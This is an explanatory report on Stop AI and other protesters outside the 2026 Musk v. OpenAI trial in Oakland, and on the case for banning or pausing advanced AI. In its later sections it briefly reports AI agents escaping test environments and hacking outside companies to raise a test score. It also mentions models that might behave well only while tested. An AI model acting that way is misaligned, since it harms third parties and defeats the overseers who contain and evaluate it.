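# Protests by Stop AI and other activists outside the Musk v. OpenAI trial (Oakland, 2026)

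## What was the Musk v. OpenAI trial about, and who is Stop AI?

In April and May 2026, a federal jury in Oakland, California, heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Several groups of activists protested outside the courthouse, the Ronald V. Dellums Federal Building. One was Stop AI, a small group from the East Bay, which includes Oakland, that wants a permanent global ban on artificial superintelligence. Organisers called noon protests for Tuesdays and Thursdays in May. They said they wanted to use the presence of the press to demand an end to the AI race and to object to AI's use of artists' work.

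The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build more capable AI first. Critics say it pushes competitors to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Many competitors are aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI and means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Musk's lawsuit was about a narrower issue, what OpenAI's leaders owed to a donor and to a charity.

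### Musk's case and OpenAI's answer

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI safely for the benefit of humanity. Musk gave it about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. The next year, OpenAI's leaders created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' earnings, because they needed money for computing and staff. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023. In 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. This chronology comes from Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). The two sides disputed what Musk's donations required OpenAI to do.

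Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and brought the federal case that August. He started with 26 claims. In an April 2026 filing, OpenAI (2026) told the court that only four of those against the company and its leaders were still headed for trial: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and two kinds of fraud, actual and constructive. The judge dismissed the case in May, and her ruling on OpenAI and its leaders concerned breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

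A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a charitable purpose and the recipient takes on a duty to use it for that purpose. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that the $38 million had created such a trust and that the turn to profit had breached it. Musk summed up his case to the jurors by saying "it's not OK to steal a charity". To agree with Molo, the jury would have had to find that Altman and Brockman's early communications with Musk amounted to a formal trust, and that the two men violated it by restructuring OpenAI so that the nonprofit's board no longer had sole control of the business. The unjust enrichment claim concerned where the money went. Brockman disclosed at trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

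OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever. In her closing argument for OpenAI, Sarah Eddy said that no testimony or document showed any restriction on Musk's gifts, and that Musk had joined many discussions about a for-profit arm before he left the board. OpenAI said he sued because he could not control the company and wanted to help xAI, the rival he launched in 2023. It also argued that he had waited too long to sue.

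OpenAI's lawyers said the restructuring was necessary to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). The activists protesting outside the trial wanted that race to end.

Musk asked for as much as $134 billion (some reports said $150 billion), to be paid to OpenAI's nonprofit arm rather than to him. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and unwind the 2025 conversion. OpenAI objected in its April filing that Musk had abandoned the only remedy he had pursued and could not substitute new ones just before trial. The stakes were high for the company, which was preparing to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. But none of the orders Musk sought would have barred OpenAI or its competitors from building more capable AI.

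### The timetable and the verdict

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers and the lawyers spent five hours on Monday 27 April questioning a pool of 40 people and selected nine jurors, according to Bloomberg's *Musk v. Altman Jurors 'Rose Up to the Plate,' Judge Seats Nine* (2026). "The reality is that people don't like him," the judge said of Musk, noting that many people did not like Altman either. Some in the pool had worries about AI similar to those of the protesters outside. Several feared that it would displace workers on a large scale, and one man was uneasy about how fast it was developing.

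The judge had vowed to finish jury selection in time for opening statements on Tuesday 28 April, according to KTVU's *Protestors rally, as 9 jurors selected in Musk v. Altman and OpenAI trial*, and Musk took the stand that day (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Musk v. Altman trial* (2026) listed the hours of session as generally 8 a.m. to 2 p.m., Monday to Thursday, until about 21 May. A protest at noon on a Tuesday or Thursday would therefore fall in court hours, when anyone following the testimony in person would be indoors unless the judge had called a recess. From 4 May the court also streamed live audio, so reporters could follow the case without coming to Oakland.

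Lawyers made their closing arguments on Thursday 14 May. The jurors deliberated for two hours on Monday 18 May, and the case ended that day. The only Tuesdays and Thursdays in May that fell during the trial were therefore the 5th, 7th, 12th and 14th.

The jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the period as three years. Three years before the federal suit was August 2021, when OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary was already about two years old. The jurors answered only the timing questions on the verdict form, so they did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity.

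The jury was advisory, so the judge could adopt or reject its verdict. Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed Musk's claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding, "which is why I was prepared to dismiss on the spot".

Musk complained that the judge and jury had ruled only on a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his post saying that the result set "a precedent to loot charities". As of early December 2026, the press appears not to have reported any filing or ruling in the appeal. The judge had suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date by which Musk should have sued depended on facts, and appeals courts are reluctant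 to overturn findings of fact.

### Stop AI

Stop AI began in 2024 as a breakaway from PauseAI, an older and more cautious protest movement. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to use illegal civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI's American sister organisation, told Sharon Goldman of Fortune. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the fullest short history of the split. A July 2025 press release (Stop AI, 2025) lists a third co-founder, Derek Allen.

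The leadership has since changed. In November 2025 the interim leader was Matthew Hall, also known as Yakko, according to *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025). By April 2026 the group had five co-leaders, including Valerie Sizemore, who is also press coordinator. Wynd Kaufmyn, a lead organiser and former City College of San Francisco teacher, became the first member to stand trial in San Francisco over a blockade of OpenAI in 2026.

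Accounts differ on whether Reichstadter still belongs to Stop AI. The group wrote in April 2026 that it had removed both him and Kirchner, who disappeared late in 2025, during 2025. But Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, a local report from 2026, describes Reichstadter as currently affiliated, and he spoke at the group's press conference on the day Kaufmyn's trial was due to begin. Both accounts may be right, since Stop AI is loosely organised and he could have lost his position but kept turning up. The group is also small. About 20 people came to that press conference, most of them in red, the group's colour, and about 20 came to another after the verdict.

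Hall described the aim as "a permanent global ban on the development of artificial super intelligence". The group's written proposal goes further. In it, Stop AI asks governments to ban "smarter-than-human AI", which it equates with AGI and says could cause human extinction. But the detailed demands also cover any general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Read literally, that would outlaw the leading chatbots now in use.

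Stop AI pursues this goal through ordinary protests and nonviolent law-breaking. Members have blocked the entrances of OpenAI's offices, and Reichstadter went on a 30-day hunger strike outside the headquarters of Anthropic, another AI company. The proposal cites a study by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth to explain the strategy. Stop AI takes from it that peaceful movements usually succeed against tyrannical governments once they engage 3.5% of the population, which would be roughly 12 million people in the United States. The study is about bringing down governments, not persuading them to ban a technology, and Stop AI says it cites the figure only to show the power of peaceful protest.

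The group's insistence on nonviolence was under unusual scrutiny when the trial opened. On 10 April, seventeen days before jury selection, someone tried to firebomb Altman's home in San Francisco. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned the attack and said that the suspect, Daniel Moreno-Gama, had never been a member. But some months earlier he had joined Stop AI's public online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says it answered with a firm yes and he stopped posting. Sizemore told Goldman that some members were now anxious, but that the attack made nonviolent organising more important, because organising gave people "something other than violence to do".

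Until then, Stop AI had mostly protested at the doors of AI companies. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that after her conviction, Kaufmyn said organisers were beginning to turn to the legislators in San Francisco's City Hall, "the ones that need to stop those companies". The federal courthouse was a different kind of site, where nobody had the power to grant a global ban but Stop AI could reach reporters.

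### The other groups

Stop the AI Race is a separate campaign that asks for less than Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban. It wants the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to a pause if all the other companies agree to the same, according to San Francisco Download's *Stop the AI Race Rally Targets Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026). The campaign's organiser, Michael Trazzi, drew nearly 200 people to a march past three companies' offices in March 2026, according to Coinlive's *San Francisco Streets Become A Stage For AI Opposition* (2026). Stop AI took part in a Stop the AI Race protest that month.

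Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. The group seeks a halt to the most powerful general AI systems at least until developers know how to build them safely, and it uses only lawful protest. Elmore's PauseAI US is formally a separate organisation. The researcher David Krueger founded Evitable, an AI safety nonprofit that Sizemore has called loosely affiliated with Stop AI.

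The roughly 25 protesters whom Bloomberg reported outside the courthouse on the day of jury selection included members of QuitGPT, a group that has protested at OpenAI's offices, and people from Tesla Takedown, a campaign against Musk. On 18 May, the last day of the case, Cull (2026) photographed Stop AI protesters speaking to the press outside the building. No similar record has been found for PauseAI, Stop the AI Race or Evitable.

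## What happened outside the courthouse?

The protests outside the courthouse began on Monday 27 April, the day of jury selection, and the last one on record was on Monday 18 May, the day of the verdict. Organisers also called for noon protests on Tuesdays and Thursdays in May, but these are less well documented. A photograph confirms a protest on one of those dates, and a news report probably describes a rally on another, but neither source names Stop AI.

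### The opening week

Members of Tesla Takedown and QuitGPT attended a protest during jury selection that its organisers called "Everyone Sucks Here". Bloomberg reported that the protest targeted both Musk and Altman, but its report did not mention Stop AI. A photograph in the Associated Press' *Elon Musk and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman head to court* (2026) shows protesters giving interviews outside the building on the first day.

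Mike Isaac, who covered the trial for the New York Times, mentioned Stop AI in his account of the same week. A member of a computer hardware forum, philb2 (2026), reposted Isaac's 11 May article in *Inside the Courtroom Circus With Elon Musk and Sam Altman*. Isaac wrote that when the trial began, a member of Stop AI stood outside with an oversized cardboard cutout of Musk in a bathing suit, from a picture paparazzi had taken a few years earlier when he was on holiday on a superyacht off Mykonos. Another group brought an inflatable "tube man", the kind used by car dealerships, with "Elon Sucks" on it in white letters. One woman held a handwritten sign that read "Musk v Altman: Everyone sucks here."

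Her sign echoed the title of Monday's event, so Isaac may have been describing that protest. But he gave no date beyond the week, and protesters could have used the props on more than one day. Musk, the subject of the cutout, did not attend jury selection on Monday. He testified from Tuesday to Thursday, but the court let him and Altman drive in through the garage, away from the people at the front door. Brockman walked in through the main entrance.

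The slogans that Isaac and Bloomberg recorded mocked the two men and did not mention superintelligence, the AI race or artists' work. That suited Tesla Takedown, whose quarrel is with Musk, better than Stop AI, which would want OpenAI to stop regardless of who won the case. Red banners with the plainer demand "STOP AI" also appeared outside the courthouse, though it is unclear on which days.

The crowd that week was much larger than the protest, so descriptions of "crowds" at the trial are a poor guide to how many people came to protest. Isaac met local college students who admired Musk and had rushed to the courthouse hoping to see him. Other people arrived well before the building opened at 7 a.m. to queue for one of the 30 unreserved seats in the courtroom.

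### The Tuesdays and Thursdays in May

The organisers' original notice of the noon protests has not been found, so it is not known whether Stop AI called them alone or with other groups. The notice may survive on Stop AI's website or social media accounts, or in an event calendar used by Bay Area activists. It would show only what the organisers planned, and some of the protests may have drawn nobody.

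The schedule included the four dates before the verdict and also the 19th, 21st, 26th and 28th. The organisers could reasonably have expected the 19th and 21st to be useful too, given the trial end date that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had estimated.

The Guardian's reporter saw protesters in the afternoons. They may have come for a protest called for court hours, since people who gathered at noon and stayed for two hours would have been there when the lawyers and reporters came out. They could equally have been a different group that arrived later.

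By Tuesday 5 May, the first scheduled date, the press and the crowds had thinned since Musk finished testifying, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), a Northern California news site. Brockman, who was on the stand that day, told the jury that he did not think any one person should control AGI, and that Musk had wanted absolute control of a for-profit OpenAI. The site reported that the queue for seats on Thursday 7 May was the shortest since the trial began.

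Neither of those reports mentions a protest, but this is weak evidence that nobody came, because both are mainly about the testimony and a reporter following it would have been indoors at noon. Isaac's article is more informative because he had described the earlier protests. After both dates had passed, he wrote that the carnival outside had quieted and "the protest balloons deflated". Any protests on 5 and 7 May were probably small.

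On 7 May, the jury heard evidence close to Stop AI's concerns. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on a team that studied the risks of AGI, testified that she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband her team and its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping AI under human control. Musk's lawyers then asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom they had hired, to assume that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that OpenAI's board should not have tolerated such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

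Tuesday 12 May is the only scheduled date with firm evidence of a protest. A photograph by Josh Edelson of the news agency AFP is captioned "AI protesters chant outside the federal courthouse during proceedings". The caption doesn't include the time, the number of protesters or the name of any group. The picture later illustrated Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026), an August article about the Stop AI organiser Wynd Kaufmyn. This doesn't show that the protesters belonged to Stop AI, since news sites often illustrate a story with an agency picture of a related event.

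The protesters came on a good day for press attention, whether or not they planned it. A trial recap in the forum thread where philb2 posted Isaac's article lists Altman's testimony under day ten, 12 May.

Because the protests followed a fixed weekly schedule, they did not always coincide with relevant testimony about the AI race. Organisers had called no protest for Wednesday 13 May, when Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, told the jury about a 2018 staff meeting at which Musk explained why he was leaving. According to Achiam, Musk said he would start his own AI effort and wanted to "build it very fast", because he worried about what someone else might do with the technology if they got it first. Achiam told him that this was unsafe and reckless, and Musk called him a jackass.

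### The labour and climate rally

A broader coalition also rallied outside the courthouse in mid-May. It included labour unions, nursing groups, climate and environmental organisations, and technology campaigners, according to *Anti-AI Protesters Gather Outside U.S. Federal Court Ahead of Elon Musks Lawsuit* (2026), a report by the Thai news outlet Thairath. Speakers objected to data centres' energy use and potential pollution, and feared that AI would replace workers. Nurses and union representatives warned that unregulated AI could make hospitals and workplaces less safe by giving people less say over decisions there.

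The rally must have taken place by 7.08 p.m. on Thursday 14 May in Oakland, when Thairath published its report (9.08 a.m. on 15 May in Thailand). Thairath's date of 15 May therefore cannot be right in California time. Thursday was the day of closing arguments and also one of the scheduled protest dates. Thailand Edition's *Anti-AI Protestors Rally Outside US Court Over Elon Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026) says the rally coincided with the end of those arguments, but it summarises Thairath's report and so adds little independent support.

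The best estimate for the date of the rally is 14 May. Thairath wrote that the jury trial was expected to begin on Monday, which would fit a rally shortly before jury selection in April, but the same report says the trial was already under way. The writer more likely confused the start of the trial with the start of the jury's deliberations, which were due on Monday 18 May.

Thairath does not say who organised the rally, how many people came or what time it was held, and it does not mention Stop AI. The group may have taken part, or the rally may even have been that Thursday's noon protest, described differently. But the complaints do not match the noon protests' announced purpose very well. Thairath reported nothing about superintelligence or artists' work, and the speakers' worries about jobs, hospitals and electricity concerned AI that already exists or is now spreading.

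### Verdict day and afterwards

No protest was scheduled for Monday 18 May, but it is the only day in May for which a source names Stop AI as being at the courthouse. The jurors began deliberating at 8.30 a.m., and at 10.23 a.m. a court official handed the judge a note saying they had reached a verdict. The lawyers then spoke to reporters outside. Behind them, about half a dozen protesters waved anti-AI posters, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), an NPR report.

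The photographer Miles Cull recorded the same scene from closer up. In one picture, protesters hold signs beside Sam Singer, an OpenAI spokesman, as he tells the press about the verdict. In another, Cull identifies the people talking to reporters as Stop AI protesters. They were probably among the half-dozen protesters NPR counted, although NPR did not name any group. The captions do not include what the protesters said or what was on their signs.

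A second group, One Fair Wage, was outside the courthouse campaigning for a minimum wage of $30 an hour by 2030. The group represents nearly 300,000 workers across the United States. Its Northern California operations manager, Simone Harper, said it was using the trial to get noticed. Levy (2026), in *As the Musk v. Altman trial wraps up Alameda workers demand*, quotes her complaint that the case got "so much attention from the media" while the campaign for service workers got none. She also connected the campaign to Musk, noting that many workers at his Tesla factory in Fremont, in the same county as Oakland, earned less than $30 an hour. The group's measure had just qualified for the November ballot in Berkeley, and it was collecting signatures in other cities nearby.

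Like the organisers of the noon protests, One Fair Wage campaigned outside the courthouse, but its campaign was about pay rather than AI, so its members should not be counted among the AI protesters. Counts of the AI protesters are known only for 27 April and 18 May.

There is no record of a protest at the Oakland courthouse after the verdict. Four scheduled protest dates remained, but the trial was over and reporters had little reason to return. *Articles ~ Petitions + June Execution Petitions ~ Events for Saturday* (Fong, 2026) lists Bay Area protests from 30 May to 4 June and includes none at the courthouse, but it starts too late to show whether anyone turned up on the remaining Tuesdays and Thursdays in May.

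By then Stop AI was calling its supporters to a different courthouse, in San Francisco, where Kaufmyn was due to stand trial. Fong's list includes a gathering for the trial on Monday 1 June. People were invited to a press conference at City Hall and then to walk across the street to the court. The notice read "Wear red or come with signs!" According to the notice, there would be a place to make signs and a table where people could leave them while they watched the trial.

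## What did the protesters mean by ending the AI race?

No one outside the courthouse appears to have explained on record what "end the AI race" would involve, so the best guide is what the groups had written elsewhere. Stop AI wants governments to ban the technology permanently. Stop the AI Race, whose name sounds closer to the slogan, asks companies to agree to halt together. Either would end the race, so a listener couldn't tell from the slogan alone which one a protester wanted.

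### A ban and two kinds of pause

Stop AI's undated written proposal asks governments to ban general-purpose AI permanently. They would shut down all work on it, destroy existing models and disband the companies devoted to making them. They would also track computer hardware as they track supplies for nuclear weapons, and cut off any company that tried to build general-purpose AI again.

The ban would at first cover any neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. Training GPT-4 took about that many. Stop AI expects better algorithms to produce the same ability with fewer calculations, so it would later lower the limit to 10¹². That figure looks like a mistake. Stop AI compares it with the power of IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, and puts Watson at 80 teraFLOPs, or 80 trillion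 operations per second. But the limit is a total for the whole of training, not a speed, and Watson would have reached it in about an eightieth of a second. Read literally, the limit would ban almost every useful neural network, although Stop AI says it wants to leave room for specialised tools.

Stop the AI Race wants chief executives to pledge to pause "frontier model development", meaning work on the most capable models at a given time. Each pledge would bind only if every other major lab "credibly does the same", according to Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*. The novelist Robin Sloan joined one of the campaign's marches in July 2026 because he admired how clear the demand was. Trazzi, the campaign's organiser, told a local television station that once everyone had agreed, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI", according to Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters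 call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*. He has since also called on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to enforce a pause within the city.

PauseAI (2024) wants all UN member states to sign a treaty, and it wants an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Large training runs would need the agency's approval. Nobody could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 without a guarantee that it was safe. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt.

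| | Who must act | What must stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | Governments, beginning with the United States | All general-purpose AI at GPT-4's level or above, including existing models | Nothing |
| Stop the AI Race | The heads of all major AI companies | Development of new frontier models | The demand sets no end, but each company's pledge depends on the others halting too |
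| PauseAI | All UN member states, though single countries could begin at once | Training of general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | A guarantee of safety, together with democratic control |

PauseAI's pause could last as long as Stop AI's ban. PauseAI accepts that alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, may be unsolvable, and says that in that case nobody should ever train such systems. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, proposes a halt until development can proceed safely, which it thinks "could mean decades".

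Public figures have backed both kinds of demand. In October 2025, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton joined a call to prohibit superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and controllable, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Senator Bernie Sanders went further in September 2026, when he became the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It defines superintelligence to include systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI.

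### Stop AI's argument for a permanent ban

Stop AI's reasoning, as its proposal and its July 2025 press release set it out, has four steps:

1. AI far more capable than people may arrive soon.
2. No experiment can show beforehand that it will stay safe.
3. If it does not stay safe, it could cause human extinction.
4. Therefore nobody should ever build it.

For the first step, Stop AI relies mainly on forecasts by people in the industry, some of which were too early. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would be smarter than any one human the following year. Stop AI reasonably answers that preparing too early is much less harmful than preparing too late. If society prepares for AGI and it doesn't arrive within five years, little has gone wrong, but if it arrives in one year and nobody has prepared, there may be no second chance. So the argument requires only a serious possibility that AGI is near.

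That possibility has become harder to dismiss since the proposal was written. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman said could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. In June, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Stop AI believes the point of no return is AI that can design better AI than the best human researchers can, because each generation could then quickly produce a more capable one.

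The second step is true if "safe" means safe forever, as Stop AI's wording requires, because no finite number of tests could establish that. But tests can't prove that aircraft or medicines will always be safe either, and regulators approve those on good evidence. A supporter of the ban can answer that people can learn from a plane crash, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control might leave nobody alive to learn from the mistake. Tests on weaker systems may also be a poor guide to stronger ones, which might recognise a test and behave well only until it ended.

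Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has used the same difficulty to attack the October 2025 statement. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he asked how anyone could prove that superintelligence was safe without first building it. This is a problem for a prohibition that ends when scientists agree on safety, since they might need to build the forbidden system to reach agreement. The objection doesn't affect Stop AI's position, because the group expects that nobody will ever have the proof.

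A better objection to Stop AI is that evidence could come from sources other than experiments on a finished system. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If researchers understood these systems well enough, they might have good grounds for trusting one before switching it on.

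They don't have that understanding yet. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

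This is good evidence that no developer can now show that a superintelligence would be safe, but much weaker evidence that no developer ever will. A permanent ban depends on the second claim. Stop AI would even protect that claim from revision, because it wants a new US agency to guard against AI's harms and says the agency's members must believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible.

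### Did researchers give a 19% chance of extinction?

For the third step, Stop AI often cites a survey. In an online notice for a protest at OpenAI's office, it wrote that 2,700 "cited AI researchers" had said there was a 19% chance of AGI causing human extinction. In its 2025 press release, the group gave the number as 2,778 and the source as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace of the research organisation AI Impacts and her co-authors.

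The 19% is a real result, but it is the highest of three averages, and the question was not about AGI. Grace and her co-authors gave different groups of respondents three different wordings, all of which asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A respondent who expected people to survive but lose control of their future could therefore also have given a high number.

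| What respondents estimated | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause this outcome | 16.2% | 5% |
| The chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 19.4% | 10% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. It is well below the mean here because a minority gave very high probabilities. It would therefore be just as accurate to summarize the second row as "Half of the researchers who answered this question put the chance at 10% or less", which is much less alarming than Stop AI's summary.

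The answers are also inconsistent with each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster, so it cannot be more likely than disaster from AI advances in general. Yet the group that considered only loss of control gave higher estimates. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, which suggests that many respondents did not have firm probabilities in mind. Only about 15% of the invited researchers took part.

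The survey cannot show what researchers think at the end of 2026. Respondents answered it in the autumn of 2023, about half a year after GPT-4 came out and well before AI agents could do a day's work for a programmer.

Stop AI's notice also cites individuals, whose estimates vary even more. It attributes a 50% chance of extinction to Hinton and 99.99% to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The press release describes Hinton's view more carefully, as a 50% chance that AI will try to take over the world within five to twenty years and "kind of fifty fifty" odds that humanity survives. All of these numbers are judgements, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a rate. Still, Stop AI's argument would hardly change if it replaced 19% with 5%, because a 5% chance of killing everyone would be an extraordinary risk for a private company to take.

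### Would that justify never building it?

Stop AI puts the burden of proof on developers, and so concludes that a technology that might kill everyone should never be built. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, supports the same conclusion by comparing the technology to nuclear weapons. It argues that avoiding nuclear disaster for eighty years took statecraft and luck, and that the luck may not hold with a technology beyond human control.

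The main drawback of a ban is that people would lose the benefits of AI. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Stop AI replies that no benefit justifies building something that might cause extinction. That is persuasive if the only alternatives are to build superintelligence now or never. But a long pause would avoid the same immediate danger, and if researchers used the time to solve alignment, people would eventually get the cures too. Making the halt permanent is justified only if alignment is hopeless, so the argument again depends on its second step.

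Supporters of a pause can also argue that people would keep benefiting from existing AI. Sloan cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who he says remarks all the time that if development stopped today, businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing the models that already exist. MIRI's plan would allow this by keeping current applications available. Stop AI can't make this argument because it would destroy the models behind many of those applications.

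### Why companies race towards something they fear

Many people inside the companies share at least part of the protesters' fear. In late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and the number soon passed 1,200. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. They said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the signatories included Amodei and Pachocki, and had not yet asked anyone to slow down.

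Axios compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose companies A and B must each choose to halt or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the two companies, with A's number first.

| | B halts | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A halts | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B halts, A gets 3 by halting and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by halting and 1 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had halted. This can happen even if neither company is reckless or ignorant of the danger.

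The example assumes that winning the race is worth something to the winner. Stop AI would dispute that, because a superintelligence that nobody controls would kill the winner's staff too. If racing alone is worth only 2, A does best by halting if B halts and racing if B races. Companies that believed this would only need to trust each other enough to stop. They are still racing, which suggests that they think the danger is smaller or more manageable than Stop AI does, or that they don't trust each other, and probably both.

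A company that halts alone gets 0 in either version, and the danger remains because its rival carries on. Real companies do sometimes pause. OpenAI said it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an AI agent escaped from a training environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company can withstand a short pause after an accident, but an indefinite one would give rivals time to take its customers and staff, and might leave the least worried developer in the lead.

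This is why Stop the AI Race asks for a conditional pledge. If A promises to halt only if B does, and B refuses, both keep racing and A has lost nothing. If B makes the same promise, both halt and get 3. So signing never leaves A worse off, provided that A can tell whether B has stopped. If B signs and then races in secret while A halts, A gets 0.

An enforceable agreement lowers the payoff from racing. Suppose that inspectors impose a penalty worth 2 on any company they catch racing in breach of the agreement. If they catch every breach, a company that cheats while its rival halts gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it gets by complying. If they catch only half, cheating gets it 3 on average, the same as complying. Inspectors must therefore catch more than half of breaches to make complying the better choice. With a penalty of 4, they would need to catch only a little over a quarter.

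### Could anyone enforce a halt?

PauseAI thinks governments could verify a pause by tracking advanced chips, inspecting data centres and chip factories, monitoring electricity use and rewarding whistleblowers. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines for producing them, so governments would have few places to watch. Some experts have proposed a deal like those on nuclear arms, with mutual limits and verification, according to Fortune (2026).

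AI is harder to inspect than missiles in one important respect, because the same chips can run an existing chatbot or help train its successor. Inspectors would have to find the chips and also know what they are doing. Aaron Scher of MIRI, who worked on its draft agreement, acknowledges that it is difficult to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, according to the summary of his talk in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025).

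The Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy group at Georgia Tech, doubts that states would allow this. It argues that the United States, China, Russia and others would not trust each other enough to stop, would not want foreign inspectors examining their software and hardware, and would have a strong incentive to cheat. It also argues that nobody could force a powerful government to comply, even if inspectors caught it cheating, and that a working pause would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever similarly wrote for OpenAI in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even this might fail.

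These objections are strongest against a permanent ban. PauseAI itself predicts that training a potentially superintelligent model will one day cost a few thousand dollars or less, and might be possible on a home computer. It suggests that governments should then consider restricting the publication of new algorithms and limiting improvements in hardware. A ten-year pause might end before such measures became necessary, but a permanent ban would eventually require them, and governments would have to monitor many more people than the staff of a few large data centres.

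China is the usual example of a rival that would not stop. Stop AI plans to win a ban in the United States first, because it says the leading companies are all there. If the Chinese and Russian governments then refuse to follow, it plans to help people in those countries resist them peacefully. It does not explain what would hold Chinese developers back in the meantime. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closing the gap with American ones. An American ban would still slow the race by stopping the leading companies, but it would not end the race.

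A conditional pause avoids this problem because American companies would not have to stop until Chinese ones did. But if a single company refuses, in China or anywhere else, none of the others has to stop. MIRI addresses this by proposing an agreement led jointly by the United States and China, so that the two countries best able to continue the race would enforce the halt.

### The companies' own proposals for limits

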